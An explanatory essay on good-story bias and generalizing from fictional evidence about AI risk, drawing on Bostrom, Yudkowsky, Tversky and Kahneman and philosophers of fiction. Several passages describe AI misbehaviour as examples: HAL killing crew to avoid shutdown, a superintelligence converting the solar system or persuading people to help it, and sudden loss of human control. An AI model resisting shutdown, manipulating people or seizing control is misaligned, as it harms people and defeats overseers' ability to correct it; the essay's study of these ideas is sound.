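# Good-story bias and generalizing from fictional evidence about AI

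## How stories can affect judgments of probability

Good-story bias is the tendency to overestimate the probability of futures that would make entertaining stories, because fiction has made those futures familiar. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the bias in *Existential Risks* (2002) and illustrated it with two futures. In one, monsters or robot warriors invade and human heroes beat them back. In the other, humanity dies out suddenly, with no warning, no fight and no civilisation to take its place. Most filmgoers have seen many battles like the first and hardly any endings like the second, so the battle may well feel more likely. But studios film battles because audiences enjoy them, and what audiences enjoy is not evidence about what will happen. Bostrom thought the sudden ending might be much more probable, though he presented the bias as a reasonable suspicion and had no experimental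 evidence for it.

Generalizing from fictional evidence is the related mistake of drawing conclusions about the real world from events an author invented and selected for a story. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and human reasoning, coined the phrase in a 2003 talk, according to the discussion forum LessWrong. His essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) gives a typical example, in which someone objects to a proposal to build a very smart AI because doing so led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*.

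Good-story bias is a skewed estimate of probability, while generalizing from fictional evidence is a faulty inference, and a person can make either error without the other. For example, someone who would be embarrassed to cite a film in a serious conversation can still overestimate the probability of a robot war, while arguing from *The Terminator* can lead someone to a reasonable estimate by luck.

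### Why familiar events seem likely

The usual explanation for good-story bias starts from the availability heuristic, which means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. To test the heuristic, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in *Availability* (1973), asked 152 people whether each of five letters (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters, and the median guess for each letter was that it came first twice as often as third. Words that start with K are easier to list than words with K in the middle, and people seem to have mistaken this ease for a sign that such words are more common. The *Availability* page in FORRT's catalogue of repeated experiments records a successful 2016 replication with about 2,900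 participants.

The availability heuristic works well most of the time because common things are usually easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency, such as a film, makes an example easy to recall.

Counting words can settle the question about K, but no count can settle the chance of a particular war or of a disaster that has never happened. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge such events by making up a short story that leads from the present to the event and noticing how easily it came to mind. The event seems probable if they find a compelling story and close to impossible if they don't. They added that a compelling story tends to block other stories with different endings. By this account, sudden extinction would seem improbable and be easily blocked by other stories, because there is almost nothing to imagine between the present and the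 end.

Tversky and Kahneman wrote that many readers must have noticed that an accidental nuclear war felt more probable after they had watched a movie about one. They were appealing to readers' experience, and none of the paper's ten studies involved a film.

Media coverage may distort people's judgments of risk less than is often assumed. For decades textbooks have taught that people overestimate dramatic causes of death, such as tornadoes and homicide, because newspapers dwell on them. The main support was a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, who asked Americans to estimate yearly deaths from 41 causes. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed that study together with two later ones from Germany and Switzerland. In all three, the media heavily over-reported dramatic deaths, but people's estimates showed a matching distortion only in the 1978 data. The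 pooled results favoured the hypothesis of no such distortion. Further analyses suggest that people judge these risks from deaths among those they know rather than from the news.

It is unclear how far this reassuring result extends to AI, because Pachur's data concern ordinary causes of death. Nearly everyone has known somebody who died of heart disease, but nobody knows a person who lived through a machine takeover. Without such experience to draw on, people may rely more on fiction when they judge how likely a takeover is, though this is a guess about how the mechanism would carry over.

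### Why detail makes a story convincing

Availability concerns how easily a future comes to mind. A second line of research deals with what happens when somebody fills that future in. By a basic rule of probability, two things happening together can never be more likely than either of them alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Every case in which both A and B happen is also a case in which B happens, so "A and B" can't be more probable than B. The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a scenario more probable than a less detailed version of it.

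In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983) described a woman called Linda to 142 undergraduates. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most of the students (85%) chose the second answer, which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The description sounds like a feminist and not much like a bank teller, and the students apparently judged by resemblance.

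The students may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist", in which case they made no error. To check, Tversky and Kahneman had 119 other students rate the probability of each statement separately on a nine-point scale, which gave them no reason to read it that way. Of these students, 82% still rated the feminist bank teller higher. Other psychologists have continued to argue that people's answers to problems like this one depend a good deal on what they think the questioner means.

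The same paper also reports experiments on predictions of future events. In April 1982, one group of students estimated the chance that a flood in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that deadly. The average estimate was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood, even though any such flood in California would also be a flood in North America. Professional forecasters at a congress in Istanbul that July showed the same pattern. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%, on average. A second group put the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations at 0.47%.

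In these two problems, the earthquake and the invasion each supply a cause for the outcome. People find an outcome easier to believe when it comes with a cause, even though the cause is one more thing that has to happen. Novelists and screenwriters supply causes all the time because plots depend on them.

The rate of this error varies, and it depends a lot on how a question is worded. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to elicit the error, and said that their percentages should not be taken as a measure of how common it is in ordinary life. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made the error. Thinking about countable cases seems to help, but a future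 that can happen only once has no cases to count.

### A story in ten steps

Suppose a story about the future has ten steps, and suppose each step has an 80% chance of happening given that all the earlier ones have happened. Every step, taken by itself, is a good bet. The chance that the whole story comes true is the product of the ten:

0.8 × 0.8 × … × 0.8 = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

If a story has ten steps, and each is 80% likely given the steps before it, the probability that the whole story happens is about 11%. The probability has already fallen to 51% after three steps and 33% after five. No single step seems unlikely, so a reader has no obvious point at which to object. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, cites earlier findings that people overestimate the chance that seven events of 90% probability will all occur. If the events are independent,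 that chance is 48%.

A long story can still be probable if each step is very likely given the steps before it. For example, ten such steps, each with a 98% chance, give the whole story about an 82% chance.

The 11% also applies only to the whole sequence. The ending may be much more likely, because it can come about in other ways. If a disaster has twenty independent possible causes, each with a 2% chance of bringing it about, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. That is three times the chance of the ten-step story, even though none of the twenty causes would make a convincing story. Tversky and Kahneman warned that judging by scenarios makes outcomes reached through a chain of likely steps seem more probable than equally probable outcomes that can arrive by many unlikely routes. So it is a mistake to dismiss a danger because one detailed account of it is improbable.

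The probabilities of a story's steps must be multiplied whether the story is reassuring or frightening. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who is calm about war with nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules) because they expect a United Nations commission to develop the technology first and keep it from spreading until there is a defence, which will then work against every possible attack, for ever. This reassurance depends on a series of steps, and it fails if any one of them does.

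### Absorption and long exposure

Research on narrative transportation, unlike the spelling test and the Linda problem, exposes people to actual stories. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, describe transportation, or absorption in a story, as a mix of mental imagery, emotion and focused attention. In their first experiment, with 97 participants, the more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs agreed with the story. The usual explanation is that absorbed readers argue back less because they have little attention left to question the story's premise. In a review chapter, Green and Appel (2024) list reduced resistance to persuasion among the processes that may follow from transportation, and note that how absorbed people become depends on the person and the setting as well as the text. The effect on readers may also be temporary.

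Cultivation theory holds that years of exposure to a medium or genre draw people's beliefs towards what it usually shows. George Gerbner, an American communication researcher, developed it with colleagues from the late 1960s by comparing people who watched a great deal of television with people who watched little. Heavy viewers tended to describe a more violent world, closer to the one on television. The theory attributes this to repetition rather than to any single programme. Applied to AI, it would predict that people who grew up watching films about robot uprisings come to expect open conflict between humans and machines. It is hard to separate cause from selection in such comparisons, since people who already find the world frightening may stay in and watch more television.

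### What the stories are about

The futures in question mostly involve existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. On Bostrom's account, a disaster that people survive can still qualify if it does drastic and lasting damage to their prospects, but a terrible war from which humanity could recover does not.

A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. It need not be hostile. In an example Bostrom gave in 2002, a superintelligent machine told to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

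A threat model is an account of what could go wrong, how, and who or what would cause it. The robot-army film and the calculator example both end badly for humanity, but their threat models have little in common. In the film, machines that hate people attack them with weapons, and soldiers are the natural defence. In Bostrom's example, a machine does what it was told in a way nobody wanted, and people have to prevent the disaster before they switch it on. Someone with the wrong threat model can prepare for the wrong danger even if their level of worry is justified.

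### Where people disagree

People disagree about how stories can legitimately be used in forecasting. Tversky and Kahneman distrusted scenarios as a way of assigning probabilities, but they allowed that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. The sociologist Lee Clarke defends "possibilistic thinking", which means planning by asking what could happen and how bad it would be, without first estimating probabilities. An invented disaster might be useful for this kind of planning even if its odds are unknown.

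People argue more heatedly about whether fear of AI comes from fiction. Some critics say it does and discount the fear for that reason. But a fear that came from a film can still have good arguments behind it, so its origin and the case for it need to be examined separately.

Another factual question is whom fiction influences: the public, policymakers, or the specialists who might be expected to know better. Fiction may draw attention to a problem people would otherwise ignore (an agenda effect), or it may change what they think the problem is (a content effect). A film could easily have the first effect without the second, or it could draw attention to AI while leaving its audience worried about the wrong machines.

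People who believe the danger from AI is real face a difficult choice about whether to use stories to warn others. Stories usually hold attention better than probability estimates, so advocates who refuse to use them may go unheard. But a vivid, absorbing story can make a claim more convincing without making it any more likely to be true.

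## The case for distrusting stories about the future

Bostrom introduced good-story bias in a single paragraph, in a part of his paper about indirect ways to estimate existential risk. These involve looking for general reasons to think that guesses about the likelihood of each danger are too high or too low. A known bias in human judgment would be one such reason. He headed the discussion "Psychological biases?"

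### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom supposed that people's sense of which futures are realistic comes from films, television and novels. His one reason was that much of what people hear about the future reaches them as entertainment. If the supposition is right, anyone thinking carefully should suspect themselves of good-story bias and worry about dismissing a dull future as too far-fetched. His remedy was to assign more probability to boring hypotheses and less to dramatic ones.

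He expected this to shift probability towards the existential risks that are harder to turn into a saleable story, and "possibly" to raise the probability of existential risk as a whole.

Correcting for good-story bias would make sudden extinction, which Bostrom called a "bang", seem more likely. It would do the same for what he called a "whimper", in which a civilisation far more advanced than ours changes gradually until almost everything people value has gone. A whimper needs no villain and could easily take longer than the lifetime of any character in a film. Bostrom sketched how one might happen in eleven steps of reasoning about evolution among digital minds, and called the result "a suggestive narrative minus literary embellishments". Leaving out the embellishments makes the argument less seductive, but a reader still has to multiply the probabilities of all eleven steps.

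The argument depends on its opening supposition, which Bostrom didn't try to prove. He called the research on biases in estimating risk ambiguous. Some of it suggests that people underestimate danger. About three quarters of motorists consider themselves safer than the typical driver, and most people think common misfortunes are less likely to happen to them than to others. But he also cited one study in which the public overestimated a wide range of everyday health risks, and another whose authors thought the data fitted rational estimation with a slight distortion. He added that even with firm evidence about personal risks, people would have to be careful about drawing conclusions for existential ones.

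Later in the paper he said he thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. He based that figure on everything he had considered, including a long survey of particular technologies, and never said how much of it, if any, came from correcting for good-story bias.

### Safety can be boring too

Bostrom's example of a boring hypothesis was sudden extinction, but a future in which nothing terrible happens is also boring. In a 2009 Locus magazine article about failed predictions, the science fiction scholar Gary Westfahl observed that a seer who announced that life would go on much the same would attract little attention. He listed seven fallacies behind the mistakes of older science fiction, including the "Fallacy of Drama", the assumption that major changes come quickly and visibly, through a single event or person.

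Westfahl's example was the American attitude to unmarried couples living together, which went from strong disapproval in the 1950s to general acceptance by the 1970s. The public changed its mind gradually and nobody in particular was responsible, whereas in a novel one brave woman would have stood up before a crowd and started a movement. Westfahl concluded that catastrophes rarely change civilisations. He also included worldwide nuclear war among the futures that writers had predicted too readily, though he conceded that it was too early to be sure.

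Bostrom and Westfahl both distrust dramatic stories about the future, but Bostrom ends up more worried about extinction and Westfahl less worried about catastrophe. Westfahl relied on the historical record, in which disasters that kill millions across vast areas are very rare. Bostrom had warned that humanity's survival so far is weak evidence that extinction is unlikely, because any species able to look back on its past has survived it, however dangerous it was. This warning applies much less to disasters that leave plenty of people alive to record them, so the historical record is a better guide to those.

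### A toy model

Some invented numbers show when correcting for good-story bias would raise existential risk and when it would lower it. None of them is an estimate of anything. Suppose the arrival of advanced AI can turn out in four ways:

- People suddenly and permanently lose control of the machines (10%).
- Machines start a war and humans win it (2%).
- People slowly lose their say over their own affairs and never get it back (8%).
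- There is no catastrophe (80%).

The sudden loss of control and the slow disempowerment are existential outcomes, with a combined probability of 18%. The war is not existential, because humanity recovers.

Now give each outcome a "story appeal", which is the factor by which fiction inflates or shrinks its probability in people's minds. The war gets 10, slow disempowerment 0.5, no catastrophe 0.2 and the sudden loss of control 0.1. To find how likely each outcome feels, multiply its true probability by its appeal, then divide by the sum of all four products so that the results add up to 100%:

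felt probability = (true probability × appeal) ÷ (sum of the four products)

The products are 0.01 for the sudden loss, 0.2 for the war, 0.04 for slow disempowerment and 0.16 for no catastrophe, which add up to 0.41. The existential outcomes therefore feel about 12% likely (0.05 ÷ 0.41). The last column of the table repeats the calculation, changing only the appeal of the future without catastrophe, from 0.2 to 0.01.

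| Outcome | True probability | Story appeal | Felt probability | Felt probability if safety has an appeal of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss of control | 10% | 0.1 | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| War that humans win | 2% | 10 | 48.8% | 77.5% |
| Slow disempowerment | 8% | 0.5 | 9.8% | 15.5% |
| No catastrophe | 80% | 0.2 | 39.0% | 3.1% |
| *Both existential outcomes* | *18%* | | *12.2%* | *19.4%* |

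With the original numbers, existential risk feels like 12% but is really 18%, so correcting for the bias makes someone more worried, as Bostrom suggested. With the duller kind of safety, the risk feels like 19%, so the same correction makes them slightly less worried. The effect reverses when the appeal of an uneventful future is about 0.035.

Both results arise because correction raises the estimate of existential risk if existential outcomes have less story appeal, on average, than all other outcomes, and lowers it if they have more. The war is one of those other outcomes, so its appeal matters too. If the war's appeal is only 1 and safety's stays at 0.2, existential risk feels like 22% and correction lowers it. In the original version, existential risk looks small mainly because the war takes up almost half of the felt probability.

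Bostrom's other result, that the bias shifts perceived probability among existential risks, is much more secure. Sudden loss of control is actually a little more likely than slow disempowerment, but in every version above it feels only a quarter as likely, because the appeal of safety and the appeal of war cancel out of that comparison. People can therefore be fairly confident that they are neglecting the less filmable disasters, even if they don't know whether they are too worried or too calm overall.

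Correcting by the wrong amount can also be worse than not correcting. Suppose someone has the felt probabilities in the fourth column and wrongly believes that safety has an appeal of 0.01. If they divide each felt probability by its supposed appeal and rescale the results, they put existential risk at about 1%, which is much further from the true 18% than their uncorrected 12% was.

Nobody has measured these appeals in real life, and familiarity from fiction may sometimes make a future feel less likely. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* who had given talks about self-replicating killing machines in space noticed that some listeners didn't take the danger very seriously. The commenter suspected that a single reference to science fiction makes many people treat the whole argument as science fiction. If so, a war between humans and robots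 might seem less credible because people know it from films.

In a chapter on cognitive biases drafted in 2006 and published in 2008, Yudkowsky suggested two reasons why people might underrate existential risk as a whole. Humanity has never been through an extinction, so nobody remembers one, and people may have seen too many films in which the world is saved at the end. Both reasons support Bostrom's "possibly". Yudkowsky acknowledged, however, that psychologists had not yet done experiments specifically on how people think about existential risks.

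### What a storyteller has to do

If fiction differs from life in regular ways, readers might hope to learn those differences and correct for them. In *Biases Of Fiction*, the economist Robin Hanson listed several, drawn from a manual for aspiring novelists. Fictional characters have stronger traits than real people, and simpler, clearer motives. They fight for what they want, especially when they meet resistance. Their plans decide what happens, and chance and large social forces matter less than in life. Open conflict is more common. Hanson added that good deeds are rewarded more reliably in stories than in life.

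Bostrom's scenario of a machine that destroys humanity to finish a calculation breaks most of these rules. The machine isn't hostile to anyone, people get no chance to fight it, and the disaster comes from a mistake in its instructions.

The manual also tells writers to make their plots more logical than life. Coincidences happen all the time, but readers won't believe one that puts the hero in the right place at the right moment, so everything in the plot needs a visible cause. This advice is about fiction in general, and Hanson didn't measure how closely science fiction follows it. But it gives a reason to expect plots to contain many causal links like the one that made an earthquake and a flood together seem more likely than a flood alone.

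Yudkowsky thought that allowing for particular distortions would never be enough. He argued in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that a storyteller can't express uncertainty. A forecaster who doesn't know what will happen can spread probability over several outcomes, or say "I don't know". A novelist can make a character ignorant but still has to decide what happens to her, and even the colour of her earrings. Yudkowsky wrote a parody of a story that does express uncertainty, in which a hero creeps through an alien spacecraft carrying a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus found at Stonehenge with 45%.

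One reader objected that an author could let dice decide the plot, and had tried to write a story with the rules of a role-playing game. Yudkowsky replied that dice don't solve the problem. An analyst can say that the stock market has a 60% chance of rising and a 40% chance of falling, but an author who rolls a die must still write that it rose or that it fell, and the reader never sees the other possibility.

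### Starting from "The Matrix, yes or no?"

In *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep humans in capsules and feed them a simulated world. Yudkowsky complained that people who open a discussion of AI by asking whether this will happen have skipped most of the work. He explained this using bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds in favour of a hypothesis. If 1,024 hypotheses start out equally likely, it takes ten bits to give one of them an even chance, because doubling ten times multiplies its odds by 1,024.

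A "100-bit proposition" is one whose odds must double a hundred times to reach an even chance. It starts as one possibility among 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits. A scenario with a hundred independent details, each as likely to be wrong as right, would be that improbable. After 98 bits of evidence, the odds are one to four, a 20% probability, and the scenario is worth discussing. Another seven bits bring the probability to 97%. Almost all the evidence is therefore needed to make the scenario worth discussing, and only a little more to make it nearly certain.

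Someone who takes the scenario from a film has none of the first 98 bits. The screenwriters chose it because they wanted an exciting premise. The film's short title also makes it easy to forget how many details the scenario contains. Yudkowsky wanted people to start instead by asking what they know, what they can't predict, which questions are important, and what they might have failed to imagine.

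The figure of 100 bits for *The Matrix* is an illustration, not a measurement, and the complaint is fair only if people mean the scenario literally. Someone who mentions the film may be asking whether machines could end up in charge of people, which is a far less specific idea and needs far less evidence. One commenter on the essay defended film references as a kind of compression, because naming a film takes a second and explaining a simulated world takes much longer, but admitted to having underestimated how much distortion comes with it.

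### How fiction sets the terms

Even a person who answers "no" to the question about *The Matrix* may have taken the topic of discussion from the film. Yudkowsky compared this to negotiation, where whoever controls the terms of a debate very nearly controls the outcome. Journalists asked him whether the future would be like *2001*, in which a spaceship's computer kills members of its crew, or like *A.I.*, in which a robot boy wants to be loved. He thought this question was as loaded as asking whether the government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich.

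People who begin by discussing robot armies tend to move on to who would win and who deserves to. Yudkowsky listed several points that they then overlook. AI could take many forms, with very different kinds of mind. The outcome might depend heavily on how people set things up at the start. It is hard to predict what something smarter than oneself will do. And people might take the problem seriously and try to solve it, which is hard to imagine when the subject has been introduced as entertainment.

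He thought the worst harm was that people who use another author's imagination stop using their own. He borrowed an example from Robert Pirsig's *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, in which a student can't think of anything to write about the town of Bozeman. She is trying to recall things she has heard that are worth repeating, and it hasn't occurred to her to look for herself. Similarly, a person who has seen many films about AI may have plenty to say about it without having thought about it.

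These observations come from an experienced debater. Yudkowsky wrote that when he raised the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time people first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He gave no count, however, and didn't compare these discussions with ones that began differently. Some of the people who mentioned a film may have gone on to reason well. Yudkowsky later wrote popular fiction, so he evidently didn't think that every use of a story does this kind of damage.

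### Films as precedents

Yudkowsky noticed that people treat films such as *Terminator* as historical cases. Very few believe that the films are prophecies, and he pointed out that the audience didn't spend 29 August 1997, the day a nuclear war begins in the films, in fallout shelters. But to him they sounded as though they were citing a nuclear war that smart machines had already started somewhere else, such as Alpha Centauri, and wondering whether history would repeat itself.

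He offered an explanation based on how people form categories. Someone who sees three zebras forms the idea of a zebra and expects the next one to be similar. Someone who watches *Star Trek* sees several Borg, villains who are part human and part machine, and may form the idea of a Borg just as automatically. When that person hears about connecting brains to computers, they wonder whether the result will be cold and pitiless. A better question is how anyone knows that such a connection makes people less kind, since the Borg are fictional.

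Yudkowsky's chapter adds a second mechanism, anchoring, which is the tendency to be drawn towards a number or idea one has just encountered, even if it is irrelevant. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel in front of people, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number that came up, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 15 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. In other experiments, absurd anchors distorted estimates as much as plausible ones, as when people were asked to consider whether Einstein first visited the United States in 1215. Participants in such experiments typically denied that the irrelevant information had affected them.

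In the chapter, Yudkowsky defined generalizing from fictional evidence as a mixture of anchoring and availability. He asked how much more a whole book or television series could move an estimate if a number on a wheel can move it so far. The question is reasonable, but the experiments don't show how much stories move estimates. Anchoring has replicated well, but in the typical experiment people see a number and then estimate a number, whereas a film supplies no number for the probability of a robot war. In the 2007 essay he also relied on research in which glimpsing a single word influenced later judgments, and several famous findings of that kind failed to replicate in the following decade.

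Yudkowsky once caught himself generalizing from fictional evidence. In a discussion about whether brain-computer interfaces would make people much more intelligent, someone remarked that the novelist Vernor Vinge didn't seem to think so, citing Tunç Blumenthal from Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*. Tunç is the most technologically advanced of a group of time travellers, yet he doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware and was crippled. Then he realised that he was using details about a fictional character to defend a claim about real technology.

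Years later, a commenter pointed out that his reply had been a sensible answer to the remark, which was about what Vinge believed. The details of Vinge's novel are relevant to that. If Vinge wrote Tunç as a man who had lost his equipment, then Tunç's weakness doesn't show that Vinge thought the equipment useless. The mistake would be to treat Tunç as direct evidence about real brains and computers, rather than as evidence of what Vinge believed.

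### When a story counts as evidence

Yudkowsky allowed for this route through the author. He thought that Vinge's decision to cripple the character could carry some weight as evidence, so long as one remembered that Vinge might have made it for reasons unrelated to forecasting. Probability theory makes the idea exact. A story is evidence for a scenario only if someone was more likely to write it in a world where the scenario is true than in a world where it is false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives the size of the effect:

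odds after the story = odds before the story × P(story written, if the scenario is true) ÷ P(story written, if the scenario is false)

The last part of the formula, one probability divided by the other, is the likelihood ratio. For films about robot wars, this ratio is close to one, because studios would make them whether or not a robot war was coming. Seeing such a film should therefore barely change the odds you give to a robot war.

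An author who understands the technology and is honestly trying to foresee its effects can do a little better. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that an engineer has a 30% chance of writing a novel about some development if it is really on the way and a 20% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a reader who gave the development a 10% chance beforehand (odds of 1 to 9) should now give it about 14% (odds of 1 to 6). The novel's events are invented, and it counts as evidence only because its author noticed something about the present that the reader hadn't.

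The reader therefore needs to know what the author was trying to do, and science fiction writers are often frank about that. Westfahl quoted the novelist Harlan Ellison, who said that writers are "merely paid liars" and know no more about the future than anyone else. In Scientific American's *What a Science Fiction Writer Knows about Predicting the Future*, another writer describes prediction as studying history, looking hard at the present and then guessing, and says that science fiction writers at least admit that they are guessing. Such guesses deserve some weight, though the writer may have changed them to suit the plot.

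A genre's correct predictions can make its authors look better informed than they were. People remember that Jules Verne wrote about submarines. Westfahl attributed such hits to the law of averages, because writers who make thousands of predictions will get a few right. To judge their foresight, one would also have to count the misses, such as space pirates who navigated by slide rule.

A hundred stories with the same plot don't amount to a hundred pieces of evidence, because science-fiction writers read one another and watch the same films. Their agreement would be impressive if each had studied AI independently, but as it is, a reader may learn nothing new from the hundredth robot uprising. A story could still be evidence for the future it describes, with a likelihood ratio above one, even if its author had no foresight. This could happen if engineers read a novel and set out to build what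 it describes, because the novel would then make that future more likely.

The test applies only to inferences from the fact that somebody wrote a story. A novel can also contain an argument, which a reader can check without trusting the author. Wei Dai allowed for this on LessWrong in 2010 by distinguishing fictional evidence from "fictional insight".

A likelihood ratio of one also means that a story doesn't make its scenario any less likely, so tracing a fear of AI to a film doesn't refute it. Yudkowsky ended his chapter with a warning about people who learn the names of biases and then find one in every argument they dislike. He asked readers to imagine a novel in which an asteroid destroys modern civilisation. A critic might call it overwrought, or say it shows the novelist's inability to cope with a complex technological society. The critic might be right about the novel, but would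 still have to study astronomy and the historical record to find out how often asteroids hit the Earth.

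## The case for learning from stories

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and frequent contributor to LessWrong, argued in 2010 that fiction can provide insight about the future, though he accepted that it can't provide much evidence. Evidence changes how likely someone thinks a hypothesis is, while insight mainly gives them a hypothesis they had never thought of and ought to take seriously.

### Hypotheses that nobody has considered

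Wei Dai's example was Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). According to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, the novel follows several quests through space for something that can destroy a terrible AI, awake again after five billion years. It made Wei Dai consider that machines might far surpass human intelligence, that this could go badly, that people might be able to improve the odds beforehand, and that better computer security might be one way to do so. He said these ideas had greatly influenced his life, and none of them requires the plot to be true. A commenter later disputed the idea about security, arguing that a superintelligent machine facing perfectly secure computers would persuade people to help it instead. People can debate that objection without having read the novel, because it is about computers and people.

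Wei Dai argues that only a mind with limited computing power needs insight. An ideal reasoner would already have considered every hypothesis and would know everything that followed from its beliefs. People work with the few possibilities they have thought of, and in effect give all the others a probability of zero.

A reader might think of three ways the arrival of advanced AI could go and give them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A novel then suggests a fourth, and on reflection she decides that it deserved 10% all along, so she scales the others down to 45%, 27% and 18%. Evidence alone could not have produced this change, because a hypothesis with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the likelihood ratio.

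The 10% has to come from what she already knows about the world. Finding two whole numbers above one that multiply to 8,633 takes a while, but if a character in a novel mentions 89 and 97, anyone can check the answer in a few seconds, and it doesn't matter that the character is invented. Hypotheses about AI are much harder to check, and a reader may mistake a vivid idea for a sound one. Yudkowsky's complaint in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* still applies to detailed scenarios like the one in *The Matrix*, because a story supplies details without evidence for them. Wei Dai's argument works best for broad ideas, such as the possibility that very intelligent machines could be dangerous.

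Even when each insight people take from fiction is sound, their overall view can be skewed. Suppose a filmgoer has overlooked two possible futures that each deserve a 10% probability, and films show only the more exciting one. After adding that future, the filmgoer gives it about 11% (10 ÷ 90) and still gives the duller one nothing, which is close to what Bostrom feared.

### Would direct analysis do the job better?

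One reader of Wei Dai's post suggested that fiction should be a main source of insight into things that don't exist yet. Another replied that in a sane world it wouldn't be, because asking directly what could happen should give more useful answers than asking which barely plausible setting would make an entertaining story. As an example, the second reader contrasted *The Terminator* with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that destroys humanity in order to make as many paperclips as possible. The first reader agreed, but pointed out that most people would never have come across certain ideas if they had waited for serious studies.

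Vinge's own career supports both of them. In a 1983 magazine article, he had described a coming "singularity" after which greater-than-human intelligence would make the future impossible to foresee. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, argued for the idea at length and predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. So nobody needed the novel to find the idea. But it was the novel that changed Wei Dai's life, and an analysis can't give insight to people who never come across it.

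Separating a story's insights from the rest of it takes some care. Another commenter got an early idea of an efficient goal-seeking agent from the T-1000, the killer robot in *Terminator 2*, and thought it later helped them understand how something could pursue a goal without human motives. The commenter also noticed that a really efficient killer would have succeeded the first time it had a clear view of its target. The T-1000 fails because the plot requires the hero to survive. A third reader at first thought *1984* had given them an amazingly useful perspective, but later decided that it had mostly caused paranoia. Wei Dai asked whether people could learn to tell insights from distractions, and left the question open.

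*Learning from counterfactuals*, a LessWrong post from 2020, proposes that people can also learn from their own reactions to stories. A viewer's fear or admiration is real even though the events are invented, and it may reveal what they want to avoid or think worth fighting for, however likely the events are. A commenter objected that it is hard to separate these reactions from beliefs about what is likely. If a novelist shows a policy leading to a happy ending, readers may conclude that the policy is good when they have learned only that they like the ending. A propagandist who knows which endings people like could use this to win support for any policy.

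### What can a film teach about switching off an AI?

A viewer of *2001* might believe, from the film alone, that an AI would resist being switched off. In the film, the ship's computer, HAL, discovers that two astronauts plan to disconnect it. It kills one of them and the hibernating crew members, and pleads with the other as he shuts it down. Has the viewer learned anything?

The philosopher Tamar Gendler distinguished two ways of learning about the real world from fiction. When a narrative serves as a "clearinghouse", readers pick up facts that the author deliberately included, much as if they had been told them directly. A reader of *Crime and Punishment* might learn in this way that ordinary Russians drank tea from glasses. When a narrative serves as a "factory", readers discover something by thinking about the story, much as they would learn from a model. For example, someone might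 conclude from *A Christmas Carol* that greed leads to unhappiness.

Philosophers have tended to regard the clearinghouse as ordinary testimony and not very interesting. Stokke (2025), in *Fiction as a defeater*, argues that it isn't like ordinary testimony at all. A defeater takes away a person's justification for a belief. A rebutting defeater does this by giving a reason to think the belief false. If you learned at school that Julius Caesar died in 44 BC, a report of new evidence for 43 BC would be a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater breaks the connection between the belief and the grounds for it. Finding out that your history teacher was incompetent would do this. Caesar may still have died in 44 BC, but you would need another reason to think so.

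Stokke thinks that a work's being fiction always undercuts beliefs based on its statements. Hilary Mantel's novel *Wolf Hall* correctly names Thomas Cromwell's father Walter. A reader who barely knows who Cromwell was, and doesn't know whether the novel follows the historical record, isn't justified in believing that this was the father's name. Novelists make things up, and a made-up statement can be true only by luck. Mantel didn't make up the name, but the reader can't tell. Being told something by another person is different, because the mere fact that somebody said it isn't a reason to doubt it.

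Readers can regain the justification if they have enough further evidence, such as the knowledge that *Wolf Hall* is a historical novel about real people. Stokke believes that readers very often have such evidence, which is why they do learn facts from novels.

By this standard, a viewer of *2001* needs other evidence to justify the belief that an AI would resist being switched off. An experiment in which a real AI system interfered with its own shutdown would help. But the fact that the film is fiction undercuts the belief without rebutting it, so "that's just science fiction" is no reason to think that an AI would let people switch it off.

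However, Stokke's principle doesn't quite cover the general claim that AI systems would resist as HAL does. The film communicates that HAL resists, but nobody in it states that AI systems in general would. The viewer draws that lesson, which belongs in Gendler's "factory" category, and Stokke takes no position on lessons of this kind.

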